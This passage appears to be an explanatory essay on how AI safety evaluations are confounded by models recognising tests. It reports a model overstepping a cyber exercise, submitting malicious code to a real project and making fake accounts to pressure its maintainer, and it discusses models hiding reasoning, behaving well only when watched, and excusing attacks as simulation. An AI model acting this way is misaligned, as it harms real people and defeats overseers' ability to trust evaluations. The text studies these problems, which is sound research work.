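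Testers can reduce the problem by removing the suspected factor in ways that look natural. For example, a reader who shortens a quiz doesn't sound like an examiner. Testers can also compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use, where a developer has permission to look. But they can't rely on the model to mention its suspicions. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Models have also become better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, says that some of these changes are happening faster than its authors expected. A model that can solve such problems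 without writing anything down could also consider, without leaving a trace, whether it is being tested.

When a model behaves well in a test it has recognised, the result can still establish that the model is able to refuse. It doesn't settle whether the model tends to refuse when nobody seems to be checking. Similarly, candidates in a driving test are on their best behaviour, so a pass shows that they can drive safely, but not that they will keep to the speed limit the following week.

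Bad behaviour raises a different problem, because the suspicion that a situation is a test can serve as an excuse. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody had jailbroken the model. The test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, so the results are evidence about the model's own tendencies and not about what the public could have got from a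 general-release model.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise to test whether Mythos 5's attacks could be excused by a belief that the whole thing was a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so the excuse fails in many of these cases. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

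When a model suspects it is being tested, there is a reason to discount its good behaviour but still count its bad behaviour. A model that wants to seem safe has a motive to behave well in a test and usually no motive to behave badly. This reasoning would not apply to a model that sincerely believed, on good grounds, that nothing it did was real. In that case the tester should find out how good the grounds were, as Järviniemi and colleagues did.

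Experts can disagree about how to read even a favourable result. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in versions of this exercise, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differ over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Similarly, Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a company reports good scores on its alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training improved the model or only taught it to do well on them.

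### Low risk without good values

A model can also be safe for reasons unrelated to its values. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning harm from models acting on aims their developers didn't intend. It gave several reasons: the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

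METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions.

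The review concerns what a model might do on its own initiative rather than what a user might trick it into doing, but its reasoning also applies to jailbreak tests. A model that knows no dangerous chemistry can't reveal any, so passing such a test doesn't show that it would hold back if it knew more.

Safety of this kind may not last. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk was low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, again partly because of what those models couldn't do. Each new generation can do more, so developers have to make the argument from limited ability again for every model, and at some point it will fail. To rely on a model's values instead, a developer will need evidence that the model holds back from harm it is fully able to cause, when it has no reason to think it is being tested.
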